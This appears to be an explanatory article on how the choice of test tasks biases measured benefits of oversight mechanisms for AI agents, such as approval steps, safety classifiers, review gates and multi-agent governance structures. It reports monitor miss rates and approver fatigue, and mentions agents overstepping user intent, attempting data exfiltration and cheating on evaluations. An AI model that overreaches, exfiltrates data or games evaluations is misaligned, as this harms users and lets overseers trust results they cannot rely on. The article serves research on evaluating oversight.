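# Task selection bias in experiments that compare oversight and governance mechanisms for AI agents

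## What these experiments compare and where task choice enters

Task selection bias is error in a measured benefit caused by the choice of test tasks. Researchers commonly evaluate a safeguard for AI agents by running an agent on a set of tasks with and without the safeguard and comparing the results. If the tasks happen to suit the safeguard, the comparison shows a larger benefit than users will get.

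*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. Current agents run on large language models, as chatbots do. Chen, Liu and colleagues note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that a chatbot's mistake is usually confined to its text, whereas an agent working in live software can mistakenly delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

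An office agent might handle staff requests by sending emails and changing customer records. It occasionally emails the wrong person or cancels an order that must stand under company policy, so the company adds an approval step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the step always blocks some actions, always allows certain low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person to approve or reject. The designer has to balance the number of prompts, because people who see too many start approving by reflex, and too few allow irreversible damage.

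The approval step is one example of a *mechanism*, meaning any arrangement that keeps an agent within bounds or catches its errors. Other examples are a rule checker, a second agent that reviews the first, a debate before a judge, and a human supervisor. To find out whether the approval step is worth having, the company's engineers write down 100 requests, called the *task set*, and run the agent on them with and without the step. Each condition is an *arm* of the experiment, and the arm without the step is the *baseline*. The company wants to know how much the step would help on the *target tasks*, which are all the requests that staff will make next year, in their real proportions. The benefit that the engineers measure may differ from the benefit over the target tasks, and task selection bias is the part of that difference caused by the choice of tasks.

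### The outcomes, and why they pull apart

The engineers would probably measure violations (forbidden emails and record changes that go through), completed tasks, false blocks (allowed actions that the approval step stops), time, and cost. No single measure is enough to judge an approval step, since a step that refuses everything has no violations.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives this reason for reporting two outcomes side by side. In that experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and payments. The assigned task required 11 of the day's 18 actions, and the other 7 went beyond it ("overreach"). In one arm, participants approved or denied every action. In another, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the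 participant. In the third, participants wrote standing rules beforehand that set each of four kinds of action to allow, ask or never. The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, and completion of the required actions stayed high in all three arms. But the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than reviewing every action did, so whether they worked depends on which outcome is used.

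Outcomes can disagree with each other on the same tasks, but they also vary between tasks, so the choice of tasks affects the comparison. If a member of staff asks the office agent to cancel an order that policy protects, the agent may well comply, which gives the approval step a violation to catch. If the request is to correct a postcode, there is no violation to catch, and the approval step can only hinder the work or leave it unaffected.

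*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports an experiment much like the office one. The agents handled customer requests in tau2-bench, a public benchmark with simulated customers, a database and a written policy for each line of business. Im compared agents without gates to agents with up to three: one that checks the evidence before a change to the database, one that sends a rejected change back for correction, and one that ends the conversation if the change still fails. Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Im suggests that the tasks explain the difference. The airline policy requires the agent to refuse under many conditions, and the airline tasks invite violations of those rules, while few of the retail tasks call for a refusal.

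Turning on all three gates had no statistically significant effect anywhere. On airline tasks with the weaker of two agent models, the gates tended to prevent forbidden changes. In 11 matched pairs of runs, the agent made a forbidden change only in the run without gates, and in 4 pairs only in the run with them. On retail tasks with the stronger model, the gates tended to do harm. In 17 pairs, the agent was right about whether to change the database only in the run without gates, and in 4 pairs only in the run with them.

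Im then read the logs of two failed retail runs and traced the failures to shortened messages. The checking gate received only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one run the order's status was at character 950, so the gate rejected a legitimate change five times for lack of a fact that was in the full record, and the run ended with nothing changed. The 800-character limit was exceeded by 59.4% of retail records and 27.5% of airline records. Im did not measure how much of the retail result this defect explains, but it suggests that tasks can suit a mechanism for reasons unrelated to risk, such as the length of a database record. People choosing tasks for a safety experiment would probably not think to balance record length.

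*AgentGuard* (2026), which tested learned guardrails for coding agents, also reports this kind of lost work. Three reviewers sorted 300 runs of 100 tasks by whether the guardrails had helped, hurt or made no difference. In 55 runs useful work was lost, typically because the agent gave up on a feasible task after a guardrail fired.

### Three points at which selection happens

The choice of tasks limits the result before the experiment runs, because an approval step cannot prevent more violations than the agent would have committed. The engineers with 100 office requests could have written 50 that tempt the agent to break policy, or 5. Im's overall rate of forbidden changes without gates, 11.1%, is an average over 300 airline conversations and 240 retail ones. If the agents, the policies and the separate airline and retail rates stayed the same, but there were nine retail conversations for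 every airline one, the average would fall to about 2.7%.

The error rates of a mechanism shift in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that stands in for the human approver in the company's coding agent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The miss rate is therefore about three times as high on the real cases as on the synthetic ones, but the two sets also differ in the type of danger, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference alone. To its credit, Anthropic calls the less flattering 17% "the honest number".

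Bias can enter through which tasks each arm receives. If office staff can choose when to use the approval step, they might use it for delicate requests. The arm with approval then gets harder tasks, which makes the step look worse than it is. The step could instead look better than it is if cautious people always use it and also write clearer requests.

A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), makes two comparisons, and only the first avoids this problem. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent, and during each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. For the second comparison, Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user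 had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The two arms had different users doing different work, so the figures alone cannot separate the effect of the classifier from that of who used it and for what. Anthropic was also analyzing its own product.

An oversight mechanism can itself affect which decisions are compared. In Yan's experiment every participant faced the same 7 overreach actions, but those with standing rules saw a prompt only where their own rule was "ask", which produced 199 prompts out of a possible 245. They approved 66.8% of these prompts, while participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3%. The two percentages describe different sets of decisions, because the rules had already removed some actions from view, so Yan does not conclude that writing rules makes people laxer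 at the prompt. The comparison of overreach blocked avoids this problem because it counts all 7 actions for every participant.

When runs crash, agents cheat or people drop out, experimenters have to decide which results to keep. If the office engineers discard every run in which the approver failed to answer in time, they remove runs only from the arm with the approval step, and those are the runs in which that step did worst.

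Such decisions can change results substantially, as a case outside the testing of mechanisms shows. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The usual measure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on an unusually large share of runs. According to Research & Development World, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them changed the task set after the fact, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust.

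Researchers can deal with bad runs better by repairing and rerunning them or by setting exclusion criteria in advance. One study in *DelegationBench* (2026) uses 12 templates for office-like tasks to test whether models ask permission when a policy requires it. Three templates did not show the model the message text it needed. The researchers repaired them and reran the 150 affected trials, so all 12 templates stayed in the study. Yan fixed the exclusion criteria before collecting the data, which reduced the sample from 121 submissions to 113 when applied.

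Some results are missing because the runs that would produce them never took place. After a refusal, an agent may try another route, and logs of runs without an approval step can't contain those second attempts. *agent-risk* (2026) tested two approval gates against a preset rule that limited harm and required a minimum level of task success. If the researchers had assumed that every refusal ended the run, they would have approved a gate that failed the rule when they ran the continuations.

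### A fair comparison and a representative one

Using the same tasks in every arm makes a comparison fair on those tasks, but it does not make the tasks representative. An experiment can also use representative tasks without making a fair comparison.

Im's experiment is fair in this sense because every arm ran the same 90 tasks, made up of all of the airline set and all of the benchmark's designated test portion of the retail set. Im could therefore compare the arms task by task. This does not show whether the 90 tasks resemble the requests that a real airline or shop receives, and Im does not claim that they do. The contrast between airline and retail shows that results change with the tasks, but measuring the bias itself would also require the target tasks.

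In Yan's scripted day, 7 of the 18 actions (39%) were overreach. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says its reviewing classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it sees, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. The classifier sees only a small share of all actions, because fixed rules and sandboxing handle many of the others. These are a vendor's figures for programmers, and a block is not the same as a real violation, so dividing one rate by the other would be misleading. But a supervisor who expects trouble in two actions out of five is probably in a different state of mind from one who has approved actions for a week with little trouble. Anthropic found something similar with planted commands, which testers stopped about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

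Anthropic's flagged sessions have the opposite weakness, because their arms were not comparable. The work was real, though flagging determined which sessions were included. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe empirical research on human oversight as mostly controlled studies of artificial verification tasks. Many of these studies make fair comparisons, but we don't know how their tasks relate to people's actual work.

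Researchers have good reason to look for tasks on which the mechanism has something to do. Someone who tests an approval step on 100 postcode corrections learns almost nothing about whether it catches violations. Im chose tau2-bench partly because in many of its tasks the right response is to refuse. Real violations are slow to collect. Anthropic's collection of real oversteps has only 52 cases because each one needed an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. Some benchmarks therefore create the risks themselves. *OSGuard* (2026), for example, takes ordinary computer tasks from an existing benchmark, OSWorld, and adds risks to them by hand.

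Tasks of this kind answer the narrower question of whether the guard recognises a dangerous action when one occurs, and whether recognising it changes how the whole task ends. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which studies how to set a guard for a reviewer who gets tired, is explicit about this limit. It uses 125 hand-picked coding actions to demonstrate the instrument and offers no estimate for any wider population. Answers to the narrow and broad questions are both expressed as a percentage of violations prevented, so it is easy to misquote a number for the narrow question as the answer to the broad one.

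Task selection can also make a mechanism look worse than it is. Suppose that gates like Im's do prevent some forbidden changes on airline tasks, which Im's results neither establish nor rule out. A team that tested them only on the retail tasks would find almost no violations to prevent, would see little except the gates' drawbacks, and might reject them. Excluding the cases where a mechanism helps most can have a similar effect. METR (2026), reporting on trials of AI assistance for software developers, warned that the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks that had been selected out.

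## How task selection changes the measured benefit

A little algebra gives both the size and the direction of the error. Let Y0(t) be the expected outcome on task t when the agent works without the mechanism, and Y1(t) the expected outcome on the same task with it. "Expected" means averaged over many runs, because an agent built on a language model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Any outcome will do as long as more of it is better, for example the chance of getting through the task without a violation. The task effect is then

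d(t) = Y1(t) − Y0(t)

and it can differ in size, and even in sign, from one task to the next.

### Arms that run different tasks

Suppose the arm with the mechanism runs on a task set Q1 and the baseline runs on a task set Q0. The experimenters average the outcomes in each arm and subtract, which gives the mean of Y1 over Q1 minus the mean of Y0 over Q0. On every task Y1(t) equals Y0(t) plus d(t), so, leaving chance aside, the difference splits into two parts:

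measured difference = mean of d over Q1 + (mean of Y0 over Q1 − mean of Y0 over Q0)

The bracketed term is the *baseline gap*, which is how much better the agent would have done on Q1 than on Q0 with no mechanism in either arm. It would be just as large if the mechanism had no effect.

Suppose an office lets its staff decide which requests to an AI agent go through an approval step. Without the step, the agent commits a violation on 30% of delicate requests and 2% of routine ones. The step cuts the first rate to 10% and leaves the second unchanged. Staff send 40 delicate and 10 routine requests through the step, and 10 delicate and 40 routine requests around it. The expected violation rate is 8.4% with the step and 7.6% without it, so the step appears to do slight harm, although it lowered the rate by 16 points on the requests it handled. The two groups differed from the start, since the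 agent without the step would have avoided a violation on 75.6% of the requests in the first group and 92.4% in the second. Adding this baseline gap of −16.8 points to the 16-point benefit gives the measured effect of −0.8 points.

When the arms use the same tasks, Q1 and Q0 have the same mean of Y0, so the baseline gap is zero. Assigning tasks to arms at random makes the gap zero on average, though chance can still produce a gap in any single experiment.

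### Shared tasks that are not typical

Removing the baseline gap leaves the mean of d over Q1, which can still differ from the mean of d over the target tasks.

Let p(t) be the share of task t among the target tasks and q(t) its share in Q1. The ratio w(t) = q(t)/p(t) measures how over-represented the task is: a task with w = 8 is eight times as common in the experiment as in real work. Averaged over the target tasks, w is always 1, because the shares q(t) add up to 1. The mean of d over Q1 is the sum of q(t)d(t), which is the same as the sum of p(t)w(t)d(t), or the target mean of the product w·d. A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, so

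mean of d over Q1 = mean of d over the target tasks + Cov(w, d)

The covariance is positive if the experiment over-represents tasks on which the mechanism helps most, and negative if it under-represents them. It is zero if the task set mirrors the target tasks, because w is then 1 for every task, or if the mechanism has the same effect on every task. Otherwise its size can be anything up to the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of d, so an unrepresentative task set can distort the measured benefit most when the mechanism's effect varies widely between tasks. Running more tasks from the same source narrows the error bars around the biased estimate but doesn't shrink the covariance.

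The formula requires every task in the experiment to occur at least occasionally among the target tasks. If no user would ever send a certain task, p(t) is zero, w(t) is undefined, and no weighting connects the result on that task to real use. If the experiment leaves out a real task, w(t) = 0 and the formula still holds, but the experiment contains no information about d on that task.

### Too many risky tasks

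Suppose that 10% of the target tasks are risky, and that on these the mechanism cuts the violation rate from 40% to 10%. On the other 90%, it prevents no violations and lowers the completion rate by 4 percentage points. For simplicity, assume it doesn't lower the completion rate on the risky tasks. Someone then tests it on a benchmark in which 80% of the tasks are risky, with both arms running every task.

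| Per 100 tasks | Target tasks | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 10 | 80 |
| Violations prevented | 3 | 24 |
| Completed tasks lost | 3.6 | 0.8 |

On the target tasks, the benefit is 10% of 30 points, or 3 points, and the cost is 90% of 4 points, or 3.6 points. On the benchmark, the same mechanism has a measured benefit of 24 points and a cost of 0.8 points. With w = 8 for risky tasks and w = 2/9 for the others, the covariance is +21 points for the benefit and −2.8 points for the cost, which accounts for the whole difference.

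Both errors make the mechanism look better on the benchmark than it is in real work. If the company considers a violation as bad as a lost task, the mechanism does slight net harm in real work, but the benchmark shows a net benefit of more than 23 points. The mechanism is justified in real work only if a violation is at least 1.2 times as bad as a lost task, whereas on the benchmark it appears to be justified even if a violation is only one thirtieth as bad.

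A percentage reduction can hide the effect of task selection. If only risky tasks produce violations, the mechanism cuts them from 4% to 1% of target tasks and from 32% to 8% of benchmark tasks. Both are correctly described as 75% reductions, but the mechanism prevents 3 violations per 100 target tasks and 24 per 100 benchmark tasks. If the experimenters report risky and other tasks separately, anyone who knows the real proportions can reweight the results and recover the figures of 3 and 3.6.

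### Tasks chosen because the agent failed them

A natural way to test a mechanism that rescues failures is to run the agent once without it, collect the tasks the agent failed, and count how many it completes with the mechanism on. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of 50 easy tasks and 30% of the time on each of 50 hard ones. In one baseline run, it should fail about 5 easy tasks and 35 hard ones, and the experimenters keep those 40.

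Suppose the researchers rerun these 40 failed tasks with a mechanism that does nothing. The agent should succeed on 90% of the 5 easy tasks and 30% of the 35 hard ones, which makes 15 successes, so the mechanism appears to recover 37.5% of the failures. Rerunning the baseline should recover just as many. This is regression to the mean, which occurs here because some of the original failures were due to chance and are unlikely to all happen again.

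The old run is the wrong baseline because the experimenters chose the 40 tasks that it failed. Its score on those tasks is therefore zero, whereas the mean of Y0 over them is 37.5%. Running the baseline again removes the false recovery, but selection still affects the measured benefit. If the useless mechanism is replaced with a reviewer that spots every failure and gives the agent one more attempt, the success rate over all 100 tasks rises from 60% to 75%, a true benefit of 15 points. On the 40 selected tasks, the benefit is 19.5 points with a fresh baseline, because the tasks are harder and the reviewer has more failures to correct. With the old run as the baseline, the benefit appears to be 57 points.

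The size of the phantom recovery depends on how erratic the agent is. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, a second run would recover nothing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent. On data like that, the phantom recovery would be smaller than if the runs were independent, but it would still exist.

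Zhao also tested a filter that seems more harmless, which drops the tasks that every model or no model solves. Zhao used METR's data to estimate whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on, where an estimate of 1 means the risk stays constant. In simulations, the filter raised the estimate by 0.149 to 0.322, while the error without the filter was between −0.021 and +0.010. The estimate doesn't measure a mechanism's benefit, so the sizes of these errors don't carry over, but Zhao's advice to avoid filtering on outcomes probably does. Even tasks that every model solves can be informative, because a mechanism could make results on them worse.

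### Alarms when violations are rare

Prevalence, the share of cases that contain a violation, can mislead even when a checker's error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose a checker catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases. In a test set of 10,000 actions, half of them violations, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. If 1% of real actions are violations, 10,000 actions contain 100 of them. The checker catches 90 and also flags 495 clean actions, and now only about 15% of its alarms are correct. In general, with prevalence π, catch rate s and false-flag rate f,

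share of correct alarms = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Overall accuracy does not show this change. The checker classifies 92.5% of the balanced set correctly and about 95% of the realistic set, even though its alarms are much less reliable on the realistic set. A checker that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on the realistic set.

Even a classifier with much lower error rates will produce mostly false alarms if oversteps are rare enough. At the 0.4% false-block rate and 17% miss rate of Anthropic's classifier, about 68% of blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were an overstep, but only about 17% if it were one in 1,000. If only 15% of the prompts in an approval step are correct alarms, "allow" is the right answer to more than five in six, which can teach the approver to allow actions by reflex.

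### Energy letters that worked best where they started

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured this kind of error directly in a programme run by the company Opower, which posts households a letter comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had tried the programme in 111 randomised trials on 8.6 million households. Randomisation made the comparison within each trial fair, but the early sites may not have been typical.

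The letters cut electricity use by 1.707% on average at the first ten sites and by 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott tried to predict the later average from the early data, adjusting for household characteristics such as heating, house size and electricity use relative to the neighbours. One method's prediction was 0.41 percentage points too high and another's was 0.66 points too high, errors of about a third and a half of the true effect. Adjustment could even make the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had more of them, so one method predicted larger savings there than at the first ten sites, when the actual savings were smaller.

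This happened without anyone cheating. Utilities often began with heavy users, who had more to save. Areas with strong environmental preferences were more likely to adopt the programme, and their residents responded more to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited for evidence from others and then got weaker results. An earlier academic experiment hung similar comparisons on about 300 doors in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times as large as even those at the first ten sites.

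Allcott's formal condition for generalising is close to the covariance formula. Selection into the trials must be unrelated to the *effect* of the treatment, after adjusting for known characteristics, but it can be related to what would have happened without treatment. So a benchmark may be much harder than real work and still measure the benefit correctly, as long as the mechanism helps hard and easy tasks equally. For the same reason, matching a benchmark's baseline violation rate to the real one does not guarantee a correct measurement, because the mechanism may be able to stop more of the violations in one set of tasks than in the other.

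Allcott also found that randomised results from other sites predicted a site's effect better than non-randomised estimates from that same site. This counts against responding to an unrepresentative benchmark by simply comparing people who chose a mechanism with people who didn't.

### Medical tests on the very sick and the very healthy

A checker for agents resembles a medical test, and researchers have studied for decades how a medical test's measured accuracy depends on who takes it. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines a spectrum effect as a difference in a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) between kinds of patient. The effect becomes a spectrum bias when it also changes how likely a patient with a given result is to be ill. In the paper's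 sample of 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test, accuracy varied with age and study setting.

Studies of diagnostic tests are most suspect when they recruit known patients and healthy volunteers separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes these groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Advanced disease is easy to detect, and healthy volunteers seldom have other conditions that resemble it. An agent benchmark made up of blatant violations and harmless tasks has the same weakness.

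Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, compared 184 studies of 218 tests. They measured performance with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately tended to overestimate performance threefold. The checker with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-flag rate has an odds ratio of 171. If the true ratio were a third of that, the checker might still catch 90% of violations, but it would then wrongly flag nearly 14% of clean cases.

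A larger study by Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) makes the threefold figure look less certain. It analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Those that compared severe cases with healthy people reported odds ratios 4.9 times as high as the reference design, but there were only five such studies, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. Other designs with separate groups reported odds ratios 1.1 times as high. The evidence was better for a milder fault, failing to enrol eligible patients consecutively, which let studies leave out awkward cases. Studies with this fault reported odds ratios 1.5 times as high, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.1.

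Selection also lowered measured accuracy. In studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, the odds ratio was about half that in studies that enrolled everyone with certain symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that people who are obviously ill may skip the test and people who are obviously well may never be sent for it, which leaves the doubtful cases. Layered safeguards for agents probably have a similar effect. If fixed rules settle the clear cases before they reach a classifier, as at Cursor, the classifier will do worse in deployment than in a test on the full range of actions.

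Reviews of single tests give mixed results. For one type of antibody test for the chikungunya virus, *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* found higher sensitivity (93.1% versus 83.2%) and specificity (99.3% versus 96.1%) in studies with separate groups than in the others. But in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of software that detects a bone disease of the hip, sensitivity was lower in studies with healthy controls (89%) than in studies whose controls had other diseases (95%). *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change after excluding four studies with control groups, although only five studies remained. All these comparisons are between different studies, which can differ in much more than recruitment.

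A test's accuracy can also vary with prevalence. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in 8 (35%) of the meta-analyses they examined. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. They think the mix of patients is a likely cause. If the same is true of checkers for AI agents, a benchmark packed with violations and near-violations would exaggerate both the false-flag rate and the share of alarms that are correct. The two errors would partly cancel, but not necessarily exactly.

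### Forecasting methods and chosen datasets

The errors in the letters and medical tests came mostly from choices people made before they saw any results. A researcher who picks datasets after seeing the results can make the covariance positive at will. Suppose a mechanism adds 4 points on six benchmarks and subtracts 4 on six others. Its average effect across the twelve is zero, but a report that covers only four of the benchmarks where it helped will show a gain of 4 points.

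In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change a method's ranking. Papers in this field typically test a method on three to six datasets. The researchers ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then searched for the subsets on which each method ranked highest. By choosing four datasets, they could make 46% of the methods appear to be the best and 77% appear to be in the top three. With three datasets, these figures rose to about 54% and 92%. With six, 77% of the methods could still make the top three.

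These numbers show what a determined selector could do, not what published papers have done. For an honest researcher, it is more relevant that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. Some methods were also much easier than others to make look good by choosing datasets. Two neural-network methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, while an older statistical method, ETS, was fairly steady. This fits the limit on the covariance, which grows with the spread of the effects.

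*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates the problem with a deliberately silly change to a standard way of measuring how similar two time series are, which is to discard the first quarter of every series. The changed method beat the original on all twenty datasets picked for the demonstration, but it was no better across the whole archive. The paper points out that a reader of such a result has essentially no way to know whether the researchers picked the datasets before or after seeing the results.

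### What carries over to agents

The same algebra applies to AI agents, and so does the most common cause of the error, which is that people tend to try something first where they expect it to work. But the size of the error does not carry over. The overestimate of a third to a half is specific to letters about electricity, so it is not a valid correction to the measured benefit of an approval step.

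Allcott also had an advantage that agent researchers often lack, because the early and later sites were all made up of real customers. Many agent tasks were written only for a test and may never occur in real work, in which case no weighting can correct the estimate. To measure the bias as directly as Allcott did, researchers would have to test the same mechanism both on a benchmark and, with random assignment, in ordinary use.

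A gate changes what the agent does next, unlike a blood test, which does not affect the disease. The share of correct alarms therefore does not fully measure a gate's effect, and experimenters need the outcome of the whole run to estimate d(t).

The target tasks are also less stable than a population of patients. A new model changes Y0 and d on every task, and people who trust it will probably give it different work. Attackers also look for tasks on which the mechanism fails, so a benchmark that matched last year's requests could overstate the protection against someone who has studied the mechanism since.

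Agents are easier to study than households in one respect, because experimenters can return an agent to the same starting point and run the same task many times with and without a rule checker. This lets them estimate d(t) for each task and see which kinds of task produce the benefit. Allcott could not observe the effect on a single household, since each household either gets the letter or doesn't. Experimenters lose this advantage when the mechanism is a human supervisor, who will remember the task the second time.

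## Governance structures tested on more than one benchmark

If a mechanism's effect depends on the task, its measured benefit should differ between benchmarks. A few researchers have tested the same mechanisms on several benchmarks, or on several versions of the same cases, and found some very large differences.

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) models teams of AI agents on seven historical governments. Each design specifies who plans, who reviews, who does the work and what happens after a rejection. Three of the teams (Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol) are chains in which each agent hands its result to the next. Two have *gates*, where a reviewing agent can reject the work. The team based on Tang China has one gate, and the team based on the US federal government has five. In the Edo team, based on Japan under the shoguns, four agents work in parallel, and in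 the Athenian team seven agents vote on a proposal. The baseline is a single agent working alone.

They ran all eight arrangements with three language models (MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the same underlying software. PinchBench has 23 mostly short tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a document, while ClaweBench has 104 longer tasks that take several steps and tools. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, and the result is the average as a percentage. The table uses their published scores to show how many percentage points each structure gained or lost against the single agent.

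| Structure | MiniMax, PinchBench | MiniMax, ClaweBench | Kimi, PinchBench | Kimi, ClaweBench | Gemini, PinchBench | Gemini, ClaweBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin-Han | +48.4 | +4.8 | +8.5 | +7.7 | +1.5 | +5.4 |
| Soviet | +30.5 | +2.1 | −13.0 | +8.2 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Mongol | +28.2 | +1.7 | +45.6 | +4.1 | −17.5 | +3.6 |
| Tang | +57.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.2 | −36.6 | +1.9 |
| US federal | +11.9 | −7.1 | −8.7 | +4.2 | −12.7 | −4.3 |
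| Edo | +52.6 | −2.4 | −9.4 | +0.5 | +23.9 | −3.3 |
| Athenian | +37.3 | −2.5 | −8.8 | +2.5 | −5.9 | −4.1 |

The gap between the best and worst arrangement was 57 to 61 points on PinchBench, depending on the model, and 8 to 12 points on ClaweBench.

### One structure, two answers

With MiniMax, the Tang structure scored 88.2% on PinchBench, compared with 31.1% for the single agent. On ClaweBench, the Tang structure scored 44.9% and the single agent scored 45.0%. A team that ran only one of these benchmarks would have concluded either that the Tang structure nearly triples the agent's score or that it has no benefit, depending on which one it chose.

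Pooling the 127 tasks gives a gain of (23 × 57.1 − 104 × 0.1) / 127, or about 10 points. Weighting the two benchmarks equally gives 28.5 points. There is no particular reason to treat either number as the true benefit, because the first depends on how many tasks the benchmarks' makers wrote and the second on there being two benchmarks. If the pooled set were the target, which nobody claims, running PinchBench alone would add a covariance term of about 47 points.

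Which structure wins also depends on the weights. The Qin-Han chain gains 12.7 points and beats Tang when each task has equal weight, but gains 26.6 points and loses to Tang when each benchmark does. If all real work resembled one benchmark or the other, Tang would be the better choice only if more than about 36% of the work resembled PinchBench.

Fei and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of these differences are due to chance. If scores on each task varied between runs as much as possible, and independently of the other tasks, an average over 104 tasks would have a standard error of 4.9 points. Eight equally good arrangements would then spread over about 14 points from best to worst. Real scores vary less than that, but chance could still account for much of the 8 to 12 points on ClaweBench, so the order of the structures there means little. For 23 tasks, the same calculation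 gives a spread of about 30 points, so independent random variation in task scores is very unlikely to explain gaps of 57 to 61 points. A fault that affected a whole run, such as trouble at a model's provider, could explain them, and only a second run would reveal it.

The Qin-Han chain is the only structure that beat the single agent in all six columns. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if every structure were equally likely to score above or below the single agent in each column, the chance that at least one of the seven would beat it in all six could be as high as 11%.

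### A weak baseline

Much of Tang's 57-point gain comes from the single agent's poor performance. With MiniMax, all seven structures beat the single agent on PinchBench, by an average of 38 points, while on ClaweBench the average difference was −0.5 points. The single agent scored zero on 15 of the 23 PinchBench tasks. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the limits of one agent working on complex tasks.

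That explanation doesn't fit the tasks very well. *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, a page by PinchBench's maker, Kilo Code, lists tasks such as responding to simple instructions with a greeting, creating a calendar file and politely declining a meeting. The same MiniMax agent scored 45.0% on the longer ClaweBench tasks, matching the Tang team. Kimi's results fit the explanation even less well. Working alone, it scored zero on 18 PinchBench tasks, yet it was the strongest of the three models on ClaweBench, and its PinchBench score rose from 21.7% to 67.3% in the Mongol structure. So the model could do most of these tasks. Perhaps the single agent stopped too early, or left its answers where the grader didn't find them. If so, some of the measured benefit of governance came from fixing a fault in the baseline, and a simpler fix might have worked as well.

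Tang's gain also can't be attributed entirely to the gate. The Tang structure has ten agents, including planners and six "ministries" that work in parallel, and with MiniMax it used about ten times as many tokens (units of text) per PinchBench task as the single agent. The Edo structure, which has parallel workers but no gate, gained 52.6 points. The scores also measure only how well the task was done, so preventing a forbidden action would improve a structure's score only if the task's rubric rewarded it.

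### When the reviewer keeps rejecting

The Tang gate sends a rejected plan back to the planner, which revises and resubmits it. This works if the planner can produce a plan that the reviewer approves. With Kimi on PinchBench, the planner often couldn't, and the gate rejected plans up to 15 times in a row. In 18 of the 23 tasks, the run reached its 32-step limit without an approval.

This barely shows in the scores. Tang got 21.6% and the single agent 21.7%, because the single agent had also scored zero on 18 tasks. Judged by score alone, the gate looks harmless, but the Tang runs used about 89,000 tokens per task, more than 20 times the single agent's 4,000, without improving the result.

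The loop depends on how the designer builds the gate. The software that Fei and colleagues used has an optional feature that forces an approval after a set number of rejections. This would end the loop but let through work the reviewer still objects to. In the US federal structure, a rejection ends the task. That avoids loops but gives the agents no chance to try again, which Fei and colleagues blame for the 12 PinchBench tasks on which this structure scored zero with MiniMax. A poor result for one of these gates therefore doesn't show that review steps in general work poorly.

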